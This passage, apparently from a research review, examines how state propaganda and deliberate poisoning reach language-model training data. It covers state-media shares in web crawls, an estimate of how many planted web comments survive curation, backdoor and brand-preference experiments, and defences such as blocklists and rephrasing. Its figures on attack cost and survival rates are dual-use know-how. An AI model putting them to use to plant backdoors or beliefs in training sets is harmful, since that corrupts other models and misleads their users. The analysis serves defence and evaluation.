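The rise happened mainly in two steps. In late 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets hardly changed. In 2024, the number from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second step to publishers blocking crawlers. They infer this from the page counts and do not report checking the outlets' robots.txt files, but blocking is a reasonable explanation for such a sudden and one-sided drop.

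The same figures, converted to shares of all English pages, show less propaganda in the data than the 93% suggests.

| Outlets | Share of English pages, 2013 | Share of English pages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled | about 0.14% | about 0.18% |
| Independent | about 0.22% | about 0.01% |

Controlled outlets supply only a slightly larger share than in 2013, and less than half their peak share in early 2017. The independent outlets have almost disappeared. A public broadcaster that blocks crawlers protects its work from unpaid use, but also removes some of the text that would compete with RT's version of events.

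The result also depends on the year of the ratings. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia from independent to controlled. "Controlled" therefore does not mean "hostile to the West". The agency accounts for about 9.2 million of the English pages in the dataset, more than all of Russia's state outlets together. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled proportion still rises from 33% to 82%. The dataset leaves out privately owned newspapers, and Li and colleagues did not calculate what proportion of all news in the training data comes from controlled outlets.

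Even so, these outlets supply far more text than the Pravda network, the best-known covert campaign. The latest crawl in the dataset, from mid-2025, contains roughly 350,000 pages from controlled outlets after filtering. DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the network's main English site in all of Common Crawl, before filtering.

### Small languages

State media make up a much larger share of the data in some languages with few web pages. The table gives figures for FineWeb2, whose data runs to mid-2024. The last column combines two of the percentages that Li and colleagues report.

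| Language | Pages in the dataset | From state media of any kind | From controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 586,000 | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 4.4% |
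| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | under 0.2% |

In Māori and Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, all the state media pages come from independent public broadcasters. Li and colleagues do not break down the Uyghur figure by country, so the pages may not all come from Chinese state media, even though most Uyghurs live in China. Some may be highly critical of the Chinese government, because the 2025 ratings count Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur for years, as controlled.

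The Chinese figure can't be compared directly with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. Li and colleagues counted pages on state outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues looked for state text on any site and found most of it elsewhere. The figures for the smaller languages may also understate the amount of state text, if other websites in those languages copy it as freely as Chinese ones do.

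Li and colleagues tested what happens when models retrieve the articles, but did not train any models on them. They asked four models about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, which Russian state media say "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian state media say was annexed. When a model was asked in a country's language and could retrieve only that country's state media, its answers moved toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. Giving the model articles from all the countries involved made its answers more consistent across languages, but the answers agreed less often with Wikipedia about who controls the territory.

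A developer could exclude state-controlled outlets from training and lose little English or Chinese text. In Uyghur, where text is very scarce, this would remove a tenth of what is available. Any copies on other websites would remain.

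## The 2026 study that tested propaganda methods on training data

A government can get text into training data through newspapers it controls, but operators without a press can also write on other people's websites. Pro-Kremlin commenters were doing this before chatbots became popular. Cardiff University's *High-profile Western media outlets repeatedly infiltrated by pro-Kremlin trolls* (2021) reports provocative comments under 242 stories, in a campaign targeting 32 news outlets in 16 countries, including *The Times*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. Russian-language media then quoted the comments under headlines such as "Daily Mail readers say…", as if they represented Western public opinion. The researchers saw signs of coordination, including an account that had changed its name 549 times, but could not establish who was responsible.

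In July 2026, Graf and colleagues tested whether comments could poison a language model. They took the idea from existing bot networks and comment spam, which earlier researchers had studied for their effect on people.

### The chance that a comment reaches a training set

Carlini and colleagues had estimated how much of a dataset an attacker could alter by buying domains or editing Wikipedia, but they did not follow the altered text through data curation. Graf and colleagues did this for comments on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance of success as a product of three probabilities:

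- 0.034, the share of crawled pages that accept comments from people without an account;
- 0.719, the chance that text extraction keeps a comment on such a page;
- 0.055, the chance that the page then passes the quality filters and the removal of duplicates.

The product is 0.13%, so about one attempt in 740 would succeed. In the 2025 experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get that many into a training set.

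| Step | Chance | Left from 190,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments without an account | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| The page passes filtering and removal of duplicates | 5.5% | 255 |

The first figure comes from a sample of Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl. The researchers found comment sections on 372,883 pages, of which 84,429 let people post without an account. For the later steps, they used the open pipeline behind Olmo 3. Its filters evaluate each page as a whole, so a false comment under a good article is usually kept or removed along with the article.

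The 190,000 attempts overstate the work the attack would take, because they include randomly chosen pages with no open comment form. Only about 6,500 comments would appear on websites, which is a small number for a professional operation. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes an internal report in which the Social Design Agency claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. The agency had a reason to exaggerate, and many of those comments may have been on social networks instead of open web pages.

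However, 250 comments would contain much less poisoned text than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. At 100 tokens per comment, they would total 25,000 tokens instead of 420,000. The 250-document threshold is also for implanting a backdoor rather than instilling a belief.

The lowest share of planted text in Graf and colleagues' own experiments on planted preferences was 0.001% of the training text. For a mix the size of Olmo 3's, that would be 59 million tokens, or 590,000 surviving comments of 100 tokens each. By the same estimate, an attacker would have to publish about 15 million comments for that many to survive. The Social Design Agency claimed more than twice as many in four months, but across many countries and subjects. A state could conceivably run a campaign on this scale, but most of the campaign's effort would have to go into a single message.

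### Why advertisements do not work

Graf and colleagues also considered advertisements, because anyone can pay an advertising network to put text on thousands of sites without asking their owners. They found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the Common Crawl sample. About 93% were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl misses advertisements that scripts load. Nearly all the rest were fragments the researchers could not classify, a few were image banners, and none was a text advertisement.

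A crawler that runs scripts would collect hardly any more advertising text. The researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser and found that three-quarters of the slots held a frame, which is a separate page from another site displayed inside the main one. The advertiser's words were not part of the main page's text, so a crawler collecting that text would miss them. In 5.6% of the slots, the main page did contain text, but it was Google's suggested topics and stray computer code. Advertising networks use frames to keep advertisements from interfering with the host page, and as a side effect the frames keep the advertisements out of training data.

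### Brand preferences before and after post-training

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to test how planted comments would affect them. The poison was short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to one favouring its rival. Models trained without poison did so a little more than half the time.

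The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate. The last two columns give the results after post-training on ordinary instruction-following examples.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% poison | Base model, 0.1% poison | After post-training, 0.001% poison | After post-training, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
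| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The base models were easy to influence. At the lower dose, the larger ones shifted more, probably because they had trained on more text and therefore on more poison. The smallest model shifted by 9.5 points with 0.01% poison, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points with 0.001%. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the two models saw about the same amount of poison. This suggests that the total amount of poison matters for planted preferences, as it does for backdoors. The results at 0.1% don't show this pattern because the preference seems to have reached a ceiling at every size.

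Post-training removed most of the effect in the larger models. The largest base model had shifted by 11 to 19 points, but only 2 to 3 points remained afterwards, meaning the poison would change the preferred answer in two or three of every hundred comparisons. Using a hundred times as much poison raised the final shift only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. The researchers wrote only 20 test comparisons for each pair of companies, so some of these small differences may be noise.

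The effect that remained after post-training was even weaker when the poison looked more like normal writing. Most of the training runs used text labeled as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which few people would post under a travel article. Without those labels, the poison still shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, but the shift after post-training was −0.3 points.

A propagandist would gain little from this, because the public mostly uses post-trained models, and a campaign that posted millions of comments could change them by a barely measurable amount. Preferences between car makers should also be easier to plant than claims about a war, which have to compete with a much larger amount of accurate text. A company that builds a product on an open base model and does little post-training of its own would have less protection.

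### Whether the protection holds in larger models

The decline with size is encouraging, but other experiments show that post-training does not always remove what a model learned earlier. The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted in 2024 survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, even after post-training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The two teams used different training data, and neither tested why their results differed.

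Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added much more text to the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. About 1% of the data described AI systems behaving well or badly in situations such as an impending shutdown. Documents about good behaviour cut the rate at which the base model chose the bad option from 45% to 9%. After post-training, in one version of the test, the model trained on these documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model without added documents. Documents about bad behaviour raised the base model's rate from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model chose the bad option less often than the one without added documents. Pretraining can therefore have lasting effects, though harmful ones may be easier to remove. The added text also came to about 5 billion tokens, far more than any commenter could write.

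Preferences that come from ordinary web text can last too. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly. After the first stage of post-training, it always answered "monarch", and it nearly always did so when they put the question in a different setting. Among the preferences that best survived such rewording, 62% matched the base model's favourite answer, compared with 21% among those that survived it least. The preference for monarchs presumably comes from a huge number of pages. Post-training may remove a preference learned from a few planted comments but leave one that a large share of the web supports. This would favour governments with a large national press over operators who write comments.

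### When a machine rewrites the training data

Rewriting web pages with language models before training is already common enough to matter. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes about 6.5 trillion tokens of machine-rephrased web text for a model trained on 17 trillion tokens.

Graf and colleagues tested this step by inserting four kinds of poison into pages that had passed the filters, then having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

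| Planted text | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Instructions repeated after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting is therefore a much better defence against backdoors than against propaganda. It may even make a false claim more persuasive by turning a carelessly written comment into encyclopedic prose.

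Rewriting would also hide a claim's origin. A model trained only on a paraphrase would probably fail DFRLab's word-for-word memory test even if it had learned the claim.

### One pipeline and no real websites

Graf and colleagues did not post anything on real sites, because that could have harmed the sites or their users. Instead, they set up their own copies of a blog and confirmed that a comment posted there would appear in the extracted text. Their estimate therefore assumes that a page with an open form will publish what people submit. Many sites have spam filters or moderators that would not show up in a page's code, so the true rate may be lower. But the estimate also leaves out sites that require an account, which would not deter a determined operator.

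The chance of passing the filters is even less certain, because the estimate comes from a single pipeline. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers text full of deliberate errors. They ran the same text through three public pipelines, and between 0.1% and 50.8% of it survived, depending on the pipeline. If the survival rate for comments varied as widely, getting 250 of them into a training set could take between 20,000 and 10 million attempts. This range is rough, because the service fills whole pages, while a comment shares its page with other text.

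The same study offers some evidence that rerunning a dataset's pipeline can help estimate what share of pages survive it. The researchers searched FineWeb for pages from a maze of computer-generated nonsense built to trap crawlers. Their copy of FineWeb's pipeline had kept 3.0% of the maze pages stored by Common Crawl. In the two crawls they searched, Common Crawl had saved 36 maze pages, and one of them was in the finished dataset. That rate of about 2.8% is close to the prediction, although a single page is very little evidence.

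None of this applies directly to the largest companies. They may use their own crawlers and filters, which outsiders cannot test, and their models are hundreds of times larger than the ones Graf and colleagues trained.

### Separating comments from articles

Graf and colleagues suggest several defences. Developers could remove comments when extracting text from web pages, or filter them more strictly than the article above them. They could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments with suspicion.

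Stricter treatment of comments is the most promising of these, because it addresses the weakness that filters rate a stranger's comment as highly as the article itself. Removing all comments would also remove useful discussion, such as corrections and answers from experts. Giving less weight to pages with open forms would affect only about 3.4% of the crawl. Comparing crawls seems less practical, since honest readers also add comments between crawls, and a page may already contain the false comment when the crawler first finds it.

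Website owners could require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and look for repetitive comments. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, was used on 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect much of the web. Many owners already want less spam, so they have a reason to act even if they don't care about AI.

These measures would do little about the Pravda network, whose operators control their own sites and don't need comment sections. Ordinary quality filters would not make up for this. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, researchers checked samples of the service's code by hand and found defects in 66.5%. After a public pipeline filtered the code, 65.2% of what remained was defective.

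### Open data and small languages

Developers who publish their data and filters may be easier to attack, because an attacker can study what they keep. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a paper on the security of fully transparent models, cites earlier research in which attackers who knew a filter got around it. In their own test, Graf and colleagues had a language model revise false comments over several rounds, using results from the open pipeline as feedback, but the comments' survival did not improve significantly. This may be because the filters evaluate the whole page, most of which a commenter cannot change.

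Openness also helps defenders. Graf and colleagues could measure the weakness only because the Olmo developers had published their pipeline, and nobody outside a closed company can do the same for its models. But *Can Open Be Too Open?* warns that poison in published training data may still go unnoticed, because the datasets are too large to inspect closely.

Developers of models for smaller languages may be exposed because they publish their data and have few web pages to train on. The paper lists Finland's Poro and Switzerland's Apertus among the fully transparent models. An attacker's 250 pages would be 0.15% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2, but a negligible share of the English pages in any large dataset. However, the attacker would also have fewer sites on which to leave comments in a small language.

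## Who is known to have used the published research

Most of the known users of the published research are defenders. The best evidence of use is a citation, or a change that somebody made because a researcher contacted them, such as the file hashes that LAION and other dataset makers added in 2023. An attack's resemblance to a published paper is weaker evidence, because people were buying expired domains and copying articles across networks of websites before anyone wrote about poisoning language models.

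### Government guidance

In 2025, official security advice drew on the 2023 study by Carlini and colleagues. The US National Security Agency wrote the advice, *AI Data Security*, with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The part on web datasets follows the study closely, adopting the study's names for the two attacks and most of its remedies.

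The guidance also repeats the study's most alarming figures without some of their conditions. It puts the cost of an effective attack on COYO-700M at $60, which is the study's price for controlling 0.01% of the images for a year. It also says analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia, but that figure was only an estimate of how many malicious edits would reach a snapshot.

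Most of the agencies' advice is sound. They recommend the hashes and the changes to Wikipedia's snapshots that the study proposed, and they also advise dataset makers to check periodically that the original files have not changed.

The agencies offer much less guidance on data crawled from the open web. They rely on the study's consensus test, which the Pravda network could pass using its own domains. They advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data thoroughly not to use it until some system for establishing trust exists. Taken literally, this advice would stop most small developers from training a language model. The agencies also concede that they cannot yet prescribe exact methods for filtering data on this scale.

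The guidance treats deliberate disinformation as a form of data poisoning but names no state campaign, although NewsGuard had published its audit of the Pravda network's claims two months earlier. Besides finding and removing disinformation, the guidance mainly recommends adding enough accurate data to outnumber the false examples. That advice is better suited to false claims than to backdoors, which extra clean text does little to prevent.

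The agencies also tell operators that a sudden change in a system's performance suggests an attack, while a gradual one more likely reflects ordinary changes in the data it receives. This advice is less useful against propaganda, because a campaign that publishes steadily for years would probably cause gradual changes.

### A model trained without Pravda

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered state propaganda out of the training data for its 30-billion-parameter model. Tilde trained the model on 2 trillion tokens in 34 European languages. The company removed the Pravda network's sites in every language, along with other domains that the EU or national regulators restrict.

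The developers call this a legal obligation and "not a research decision". The EU rules they cite prohibit broadcasting and distributing the content of certain Russian outlets, and training a model does not obviously count as either. Still, the rules gave the developers a list, so they did not have to judge each outlet themselves.

After applying the list, the developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they used software to sort that text into 200 groups of documents with similar vocabulary. They then deleted the groups whose typical words concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

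They filtered only Russian text by topic because of censorship. Russians can go to prison for up to 15 years for publicly opposing the war, so Russian web pages on the subject mostly give the official view. Waight and colleagues' findings on China support this reasoning, since state text appeared on many sites that no list of state outlets would include.

But the topic filter removes opposition to propaganda along with the propaganda itself. It would delete an exiled journalist's report on the war as well as an official statement, removing some of the scarce Russian text that contradicts the Kremlin. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that strict filtering may make the model less informed about Russian society. They did not test the finished model for political bias and warn that it may still produce Russian propaganda.

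Text in languages other than Russian went through the domain filter but not the topic filter. The developers also repeated text in smaller languages to balance the training mix. Serbian text, for example, was used about 2.2 times on average, so any Serbian propaganda from an unlisted site would have been repeated too.

TildeOpen's developers justify the filters by citing reports that VIGINUM, the American Sunlight Project, NewsGuard and DFRLab published on the campaigns. The paper's main reference list includes none of the poisoning experiments. The paper therefore documents the watchdogs' influence on a model builder, but gives little evidence about the influence of Carlini's or Souly's work.

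Some of the evidence it borrows is weak for this purpose. It repeats NewsGuard's one-in-three figure, which mostly reflects retrieval. Blocking the Pravda sites probably removed little text, because FineWeb2, one of the model's main sources, ends in mid-2024, when Common Crawl had saved almost nothing from the network's main English site. The much older Russian state outlets on the list probably accounted for more of what the filter removed.

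Bergmanis and colleagues believed that nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda in this way before. DFRLab notes that Meta filters its data and scores it for quality, but these steps did not keep out the text of an RT article that Llama 3.1 could complete. The article dates from ten months after the EU banned RT.

### What a blocklist misses

A blocklist works only if propaganda stays on the sites it lists. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used search results to test whether it does. They chose 20 narratives common in Russian state media, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe, and wrote a neutral and a slanted query for each. On 29 and 30 January 2024, they ran the queries in nine languages on Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo.

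Annotators then read English translations of 2,183 of the pages and decided whether each supported the narrative behind its query. They found that 388 (18%) did. The share ranged from 8% of the Hindi pages to 36% of the Russian ones.

The researchers combined four public lists of propaganda sites into one blocklist and checked which of these pages it would have caught. They also tested several language models and some smaller classifiers they had trained on the annotators' decisions. The table compares the blocklist with three of these detectors. The last column, F1, combines the previous two into a single score, where 1 is perfect.

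| Detector | Flagged pages that supported a narrative | Supporting pages it found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 43% | 35% | 0.39 |
| SetFit, a trained classifier | 61% | 44% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model | 65% | 76% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model | 73% | 69% | 0.71 |

GPT-5.4 achieved the best score of all, 0.73, when it read the pages in their original languages.

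The blocklist missed 251 supporting pages, 69% of which were on sites run by mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions harm Europe instead of Russia.

That example also shows why a developer might not want to remove everything the blocklist missed. A German columnist can believe that sanctions have backfired without getting the idea from Moscow, and a model trained without that argument would be worse at discussing European politics. Tonneau and colleagues measured whether a page agreed with a Kremlin narrative, a much broader category than text that a propagandist wrote or planted.

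Blocklists were also at a disadvantage in the test, because two of the four lists came from research published in 2017 and 2019, and the searches took place before VIGINUM had exposed the Pravda network. A current list should catch more, but it would still miss the *taz* commentary.

Having a language model read each page works better, but even GPT-5.4 makes too many mistakes for its results to be used without checking. Judging by the figures in the table, it wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the pages that supported no narrative. If a developer ran it on 10,000 pages about the same subjects, and 500 of them supported a narrative, it would find about 345 of those 500 and wrongly flag about 520 others.

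Smaller models often mistook discussion of a narrative for endorsement. A filter with this weakness would delete debunking articles along with the propaganda, so a model trained on the remaining text would see less of the material that protects it. People also find the distinction difficult. The first two annotators disagreed on 16% of the pages they both read, and the third usually decided that the page did not support the narrative.

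### How DFRLab used the 250-document result

DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl cites a study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "very large" and "highly capable" models. The largest model in that study had 13 billion parameters and no post-training, while the Llama model that DFRLab tested has 405 billion parameters.

The larger problem is that DFRLab treats propaganda as if it worked like a backdoor. It warns that successful operators can achieve the "permanent compromise of an AI tool with little chance of detection". That may describe a secret trigger, but a false story is useless as propaganda unless ordinary users see it.

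The 250-document result supports the narrower claim that an attacker's text can matter even when it makes up a tiny fraction of a training set. The size of Common Crawl, which contains billions of pages, is therefore not by itself a reason to dismiss 40,000 Pravda pages. But the result doesn't show whether 40,000 pages are enough to change what a model says about the war.

DFRLab lists several sensible caveats about its own methods but omits Anthropic's warning about larger models and more complex behaviours. A month after the audit, a training experiment by Waight and colleagues provided better evidence for DFRLab's concern, though the dose was far more concentrated than the Pravda network could achieve in a commercial training set.

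### Opponents of AI

Artists and other opponents of AI have made more open use of poisoning research than any state. The clearest case is Nightshade, a program that academic researchers developed to help artists protect their work. It makes subtle changes to an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong thing. Its developers showed that fewer than 100 such images could corrupt what one image generator produced for a particular prompt. People downloaded the program 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. The downloads show that many people will try a poisoning method when researchers turn it into a simple program, but not how many altered images reached a training set.

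Poison Fountain, a project targeting language models that appeared around the start of 2026, asks website owners to direct AI crawlers to text and code containing deliberate errors. Futurism, drawing on an article in the technology publication The Register, reported that the people behind it consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity and want to damage it. An anonymous member told The Register that the participants work at major US AI companies.

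Several outlets linked Poison Fountain to research on data poisoning. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, which also relies on The Register, says the project was inspired by work showing that small amounts of poison can be effective. The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain” that deliberately feed AI crawlers* names "the Anthropic paper" but says only that the project is "said to" take inspiration from it. The timing fits, since Souly and colleagues had published their result in October 2025. But the evidence is second-hand, and the only motive Futurism mentions is the group's fear of AI.

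The 250-document paper may have inspired Poison Fountain, but the project does not use its method. Souly and colleagues' documents all reinforced one another, while Poison Fountain writes a new page for every request, with varied mistakes about sports, software and much else. Such pages could make a model slightly worse in general, but that damage depends on the poisoned share of the training text, so a few hundred should have almost no effect on a large model.

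Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence of what the project has done. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, checked 322 by hand, and found an error in 68% of those, so nearly a third of the supposed poison they checked was apparently harmless. Common Crawl saved 14 pages from the service itself in the first six months of 2026. The researchers found one website running the service independently, and Common Crawl had no record of it.

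Those 14 pages are a minimum. The researchers could check only sites that people had disclosed on Reddit, and they could not trace other copies by their wording because the service never generates the same text twice.

Some of the pages could survive data curation. FineWeb's filters kept 13.0% of the service's text, compared with 8.7% of ordinary Common Crawl pages, though the difference was mostly because many of the ordinary pages were not in English. The filters removed much of the poisoned text because it looked like technical documentation, and they kept only 0.3% of genuine documentation.

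The service's computer code did better. A public filter for code kept 93.6% of it, close to the 95.0% it kept of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. But that filter works on files from GitHub and similar sites, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there.

Nobody has published a measured effect of Poison Fountain on a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one on its output. The project also seems to depend heavily on one developer, who wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and released 11 new versions between February and June 2026. In the 25 forums the researchers studied, only 4.6% of the posts about acting against AI concerned data poisoning, a category that excludes Nightshade and other image tools.

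### State-linked operators

None of these documented users is a state-linked propagandist. The leaked Social Design Agency files are the closest published view of how such an operator plans to influence chatbots, and the journalists who examined them do not mention any citations of poisoning research. The idea that the agency or TigerWeb learned from the papers is so far an assumption. It would be hard to rule out, because anyone could get the main idea from a headline about 250 documents and have no reason to cite it.

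## Whether the publications enabled the campaigns

The propaganda operators are not known to have cited the research, so any case for influence has to rest on dates, methods and motives. The answer also depends on what "enabled" means. Operators could have learned a new method from a paper, or which datasets, languages or models are easiest to reach. They or their funders could also have been persuaded that influencing chatbots is worth the money. These possibilities need separate tests, because an operator who learned nothing new from a paper might still have been encouraged by it.

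### The order of events

The table lists the main publications beside the main campaigns. The date for Doppelgänger, the Social Design Agency's campaign of fake news sites, comes from *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), for which the Psychological Defence Research Institute at Lund University in Sweden studied leaked documents.

| Date | Research and watchdog reports | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
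| 2013 | | Local news sites later traced to TigerWeb |
| May 2018 | Golebiewski and boyd: filling data voids in search results | |
| 2022 | | Ukrainian city sites with copied posts; Doppelgänger's fake news sites |
| February 2023 | Carlini and colleagues: expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits | Registration of the first Pravda domain |
| June 2023 | | First articles on the Pravda sites, copied from state media and Telegram |
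| October 2024 | Zhang and colleagues: poison that survives post-training | |
| January 2025 | Alber and colleagues: false medical articles | Dougan's speech on changing "worldwide AI" |
| March 2025 | NewsGuard: audit of chatbots using Pravda claims | |
| August 2025 | | Israeli contract for websites aimed at chatbots |
| October 2025 | Souly and colleagues: 250 documents with a trigger phrase | |
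| January 2026 | | Social Design Agency's plan for a copied encyclopedia for Germany |
| April 2026 | DFRLab: audit of Common Crawl | The agency's proposal for an Armenian copy |
| May 2026 | Waight and colleagues: state-scripted news | |
| July 2026 | Graf and colleagues: comments on other people's sites | |
| August 2026 | | First reports from the Hanover Institute |

These dates rule out several possible influences. By the time the 250-document result appeared on 9 October 2025, the Pravda network had been publishing for more than two years, Dougan had given his speech, and Israel had signed its contract with Clock Tower X. The leaked Social Design Agency files end in April 2026, before the studies of state media and web comments came out.

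The operators did not need the 2023 paper to start the Pravda sites, because they were already using nearly the same template and copying method on the Ukrainian city sites in April 2022. The paper is harder to rule out as an influence than the other publications because it appeared in the same month that somebody registered the first Pravda domain, four months before the first articles.

The order of events does not show whether the 250-document result influenced the agency's later plans. The planning document for Germany is dated 15 January 2026, 14 weeks after the result. According to the document, the operators had already created 200,000 pages, but they could have started after October because software can copy an encyclopedia quickly. Even if the campaign began earlier, the result could have encouraged the operators to continue.

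### Two different sets of methods

Attackers in the papers buy expired domains, make false edits to Wikipedia at chosen times or plant trigger phrases. The campaigns' operators publish large numbers of articles on sites they own or copy an encyclopedia and alter a few of its pages.

The papers' methods are more useful for sabotage than for propaganda. Few people see a Wikipedia edit that lasts only long enough to enter a snapshot, and a backdoor affects only people who type its trigger. An expired domain is valuable to an attacker when a published dataset lists that exact address, but a propaganda site can use any new domain.

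The closest overlap between the research and the campaigns is a method that Carlini and colleagues described but did not test, in which the owner of a domain known to Common Crawl keeps the same text there for every later crawl. The Pravda sites entered Common Crawl's archive in much the same way, but so does every other website that stays online.

Where the methods do overlap, there is good evidence that the researchers learned from people who manipulate the web, but so far no evidence that state-linked operators learned from the researchers. Carlini and colleagues cite criminals who had bought the former domains of defunct banks, and others who had exploited old domains that websites still trusted as a source of shared code. Graf and colleagues modelled their attack on propaganda campaigns, and pro-Kremlin commenters had been posting under Western news stories at least five years earlier.

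### What search manipulators already knew

Search-engine spam was an older source of know-how for the operators. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's Bing search engine, coined the term "data void" in 2018 for a weakness that manipulators were already exploiting. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd recalls that both of them knew of new brands choosing unique names to dominate the search results. The manipulators went further and surrounded a new term with material that would lead a curious reader from one page to the next.

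Such a term works somewhat like a backdoor's trigger phrase, because nearly all the text containing it comes from the people who planted it. But a manipulator wants the public to search for the term, while someone who plants a backdoor usually wants to keep the phrase secret. Propagandists could exploit the lack of competing text without knowing anything about how language models learn.

The campaigns' other methods have precedents too. TigerWeb was selling search optimisation to ordinary businesses, and the Social Design Agency's plan set targets for promoting its edited articles in search results. Katerina Sedova, the former State Department official, told Baker and Bengani that flooding search engines was the operators' "indirect way of breaking into popular chatbots".

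Copying Wikipedia was not new either. Ruwiki, an openly Russian encyclopedia, began in 2023 as a copy of Wikipedia, and its editors changed pages on subjects important to the Kremlin. It calls the 2022 massacre in Bucha a "provocation" and leaves out Yevgeny Prigozhin's recruitment of prisoners to fight in Ukraine. The agency's planned copies differ mainly in that they would hide who made them.

Operators also didn't need to read a paper to learn that chatbots were worth influencing. According to the Global Disinformation Index, 60% of searches end without a click, as people increasingly read an AI summary instead of opening a page. A search marketer who was losing visitors would try to get their content into the summaries, as many ordinary businesses now do.

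This history is enough to explain the campaigns' methods without the papers. The papers could still have influenced the campaigns, because even experienced spammers can pick up useful ideas from newspapers.

### Whether publicity made the effort look worthwhile

The case that the publications encouraged the campaigns is stronger. An operator could read in a headline that a few hundred pages can poison any chatbot, miss the qualifications, and propose a project without leaving any record of where the idea came from.

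The operator's client may matter more than the operator, because a contractor such as the agency has to persuade officials to pay for its work, and officials probably find press coverage more convincing than a technical paper. In *Weapons of Mass Confusion*, a commentary on the Lund report, onepercentrule says the agency used Western news stories and fact-checks as proof of success when it sought more money. The commentary is second-hand and polemical, but other accounts of the leaks suggest the same thing. Lawfare quotes Thomas Rid, who studied an earlier leak, as saying that Doppelgänger got its biggest boost from "the West's own anxious coverage of the project".

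The newer files suggest that the operators still valued such reactions. When the Armenian prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, denied buying a French villa, one operator wrote in a chat that the story's success had forced the denial. Such a denial can reach people who never saw the original claim.

If publicity persuades clients, watchdog reports are more likely than the experiments to have encouraged the campaigns. NewsGuard wrote in the title of its March 2025 report that a Moscow-based network had "infected" Western AI tools. Châtelet (2025) subtitled *Exposing Pravda* "How pro-Kremlin forces are poisoning AI models and rewriting Wikipedia". A contractor could use either title in a presentation to clients, whereas the titles of the experimental papers do not mention Russia.

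Later research has produced similar publicity. *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, a UC San Diego news article on the May 2026 state-media study, reports that scripted news made a model's answers more favourable "nearly 80% of the time". The article also says that the researchers used a small, open model, but an official looking for a reason to fund more state media could easily ignore that detail.

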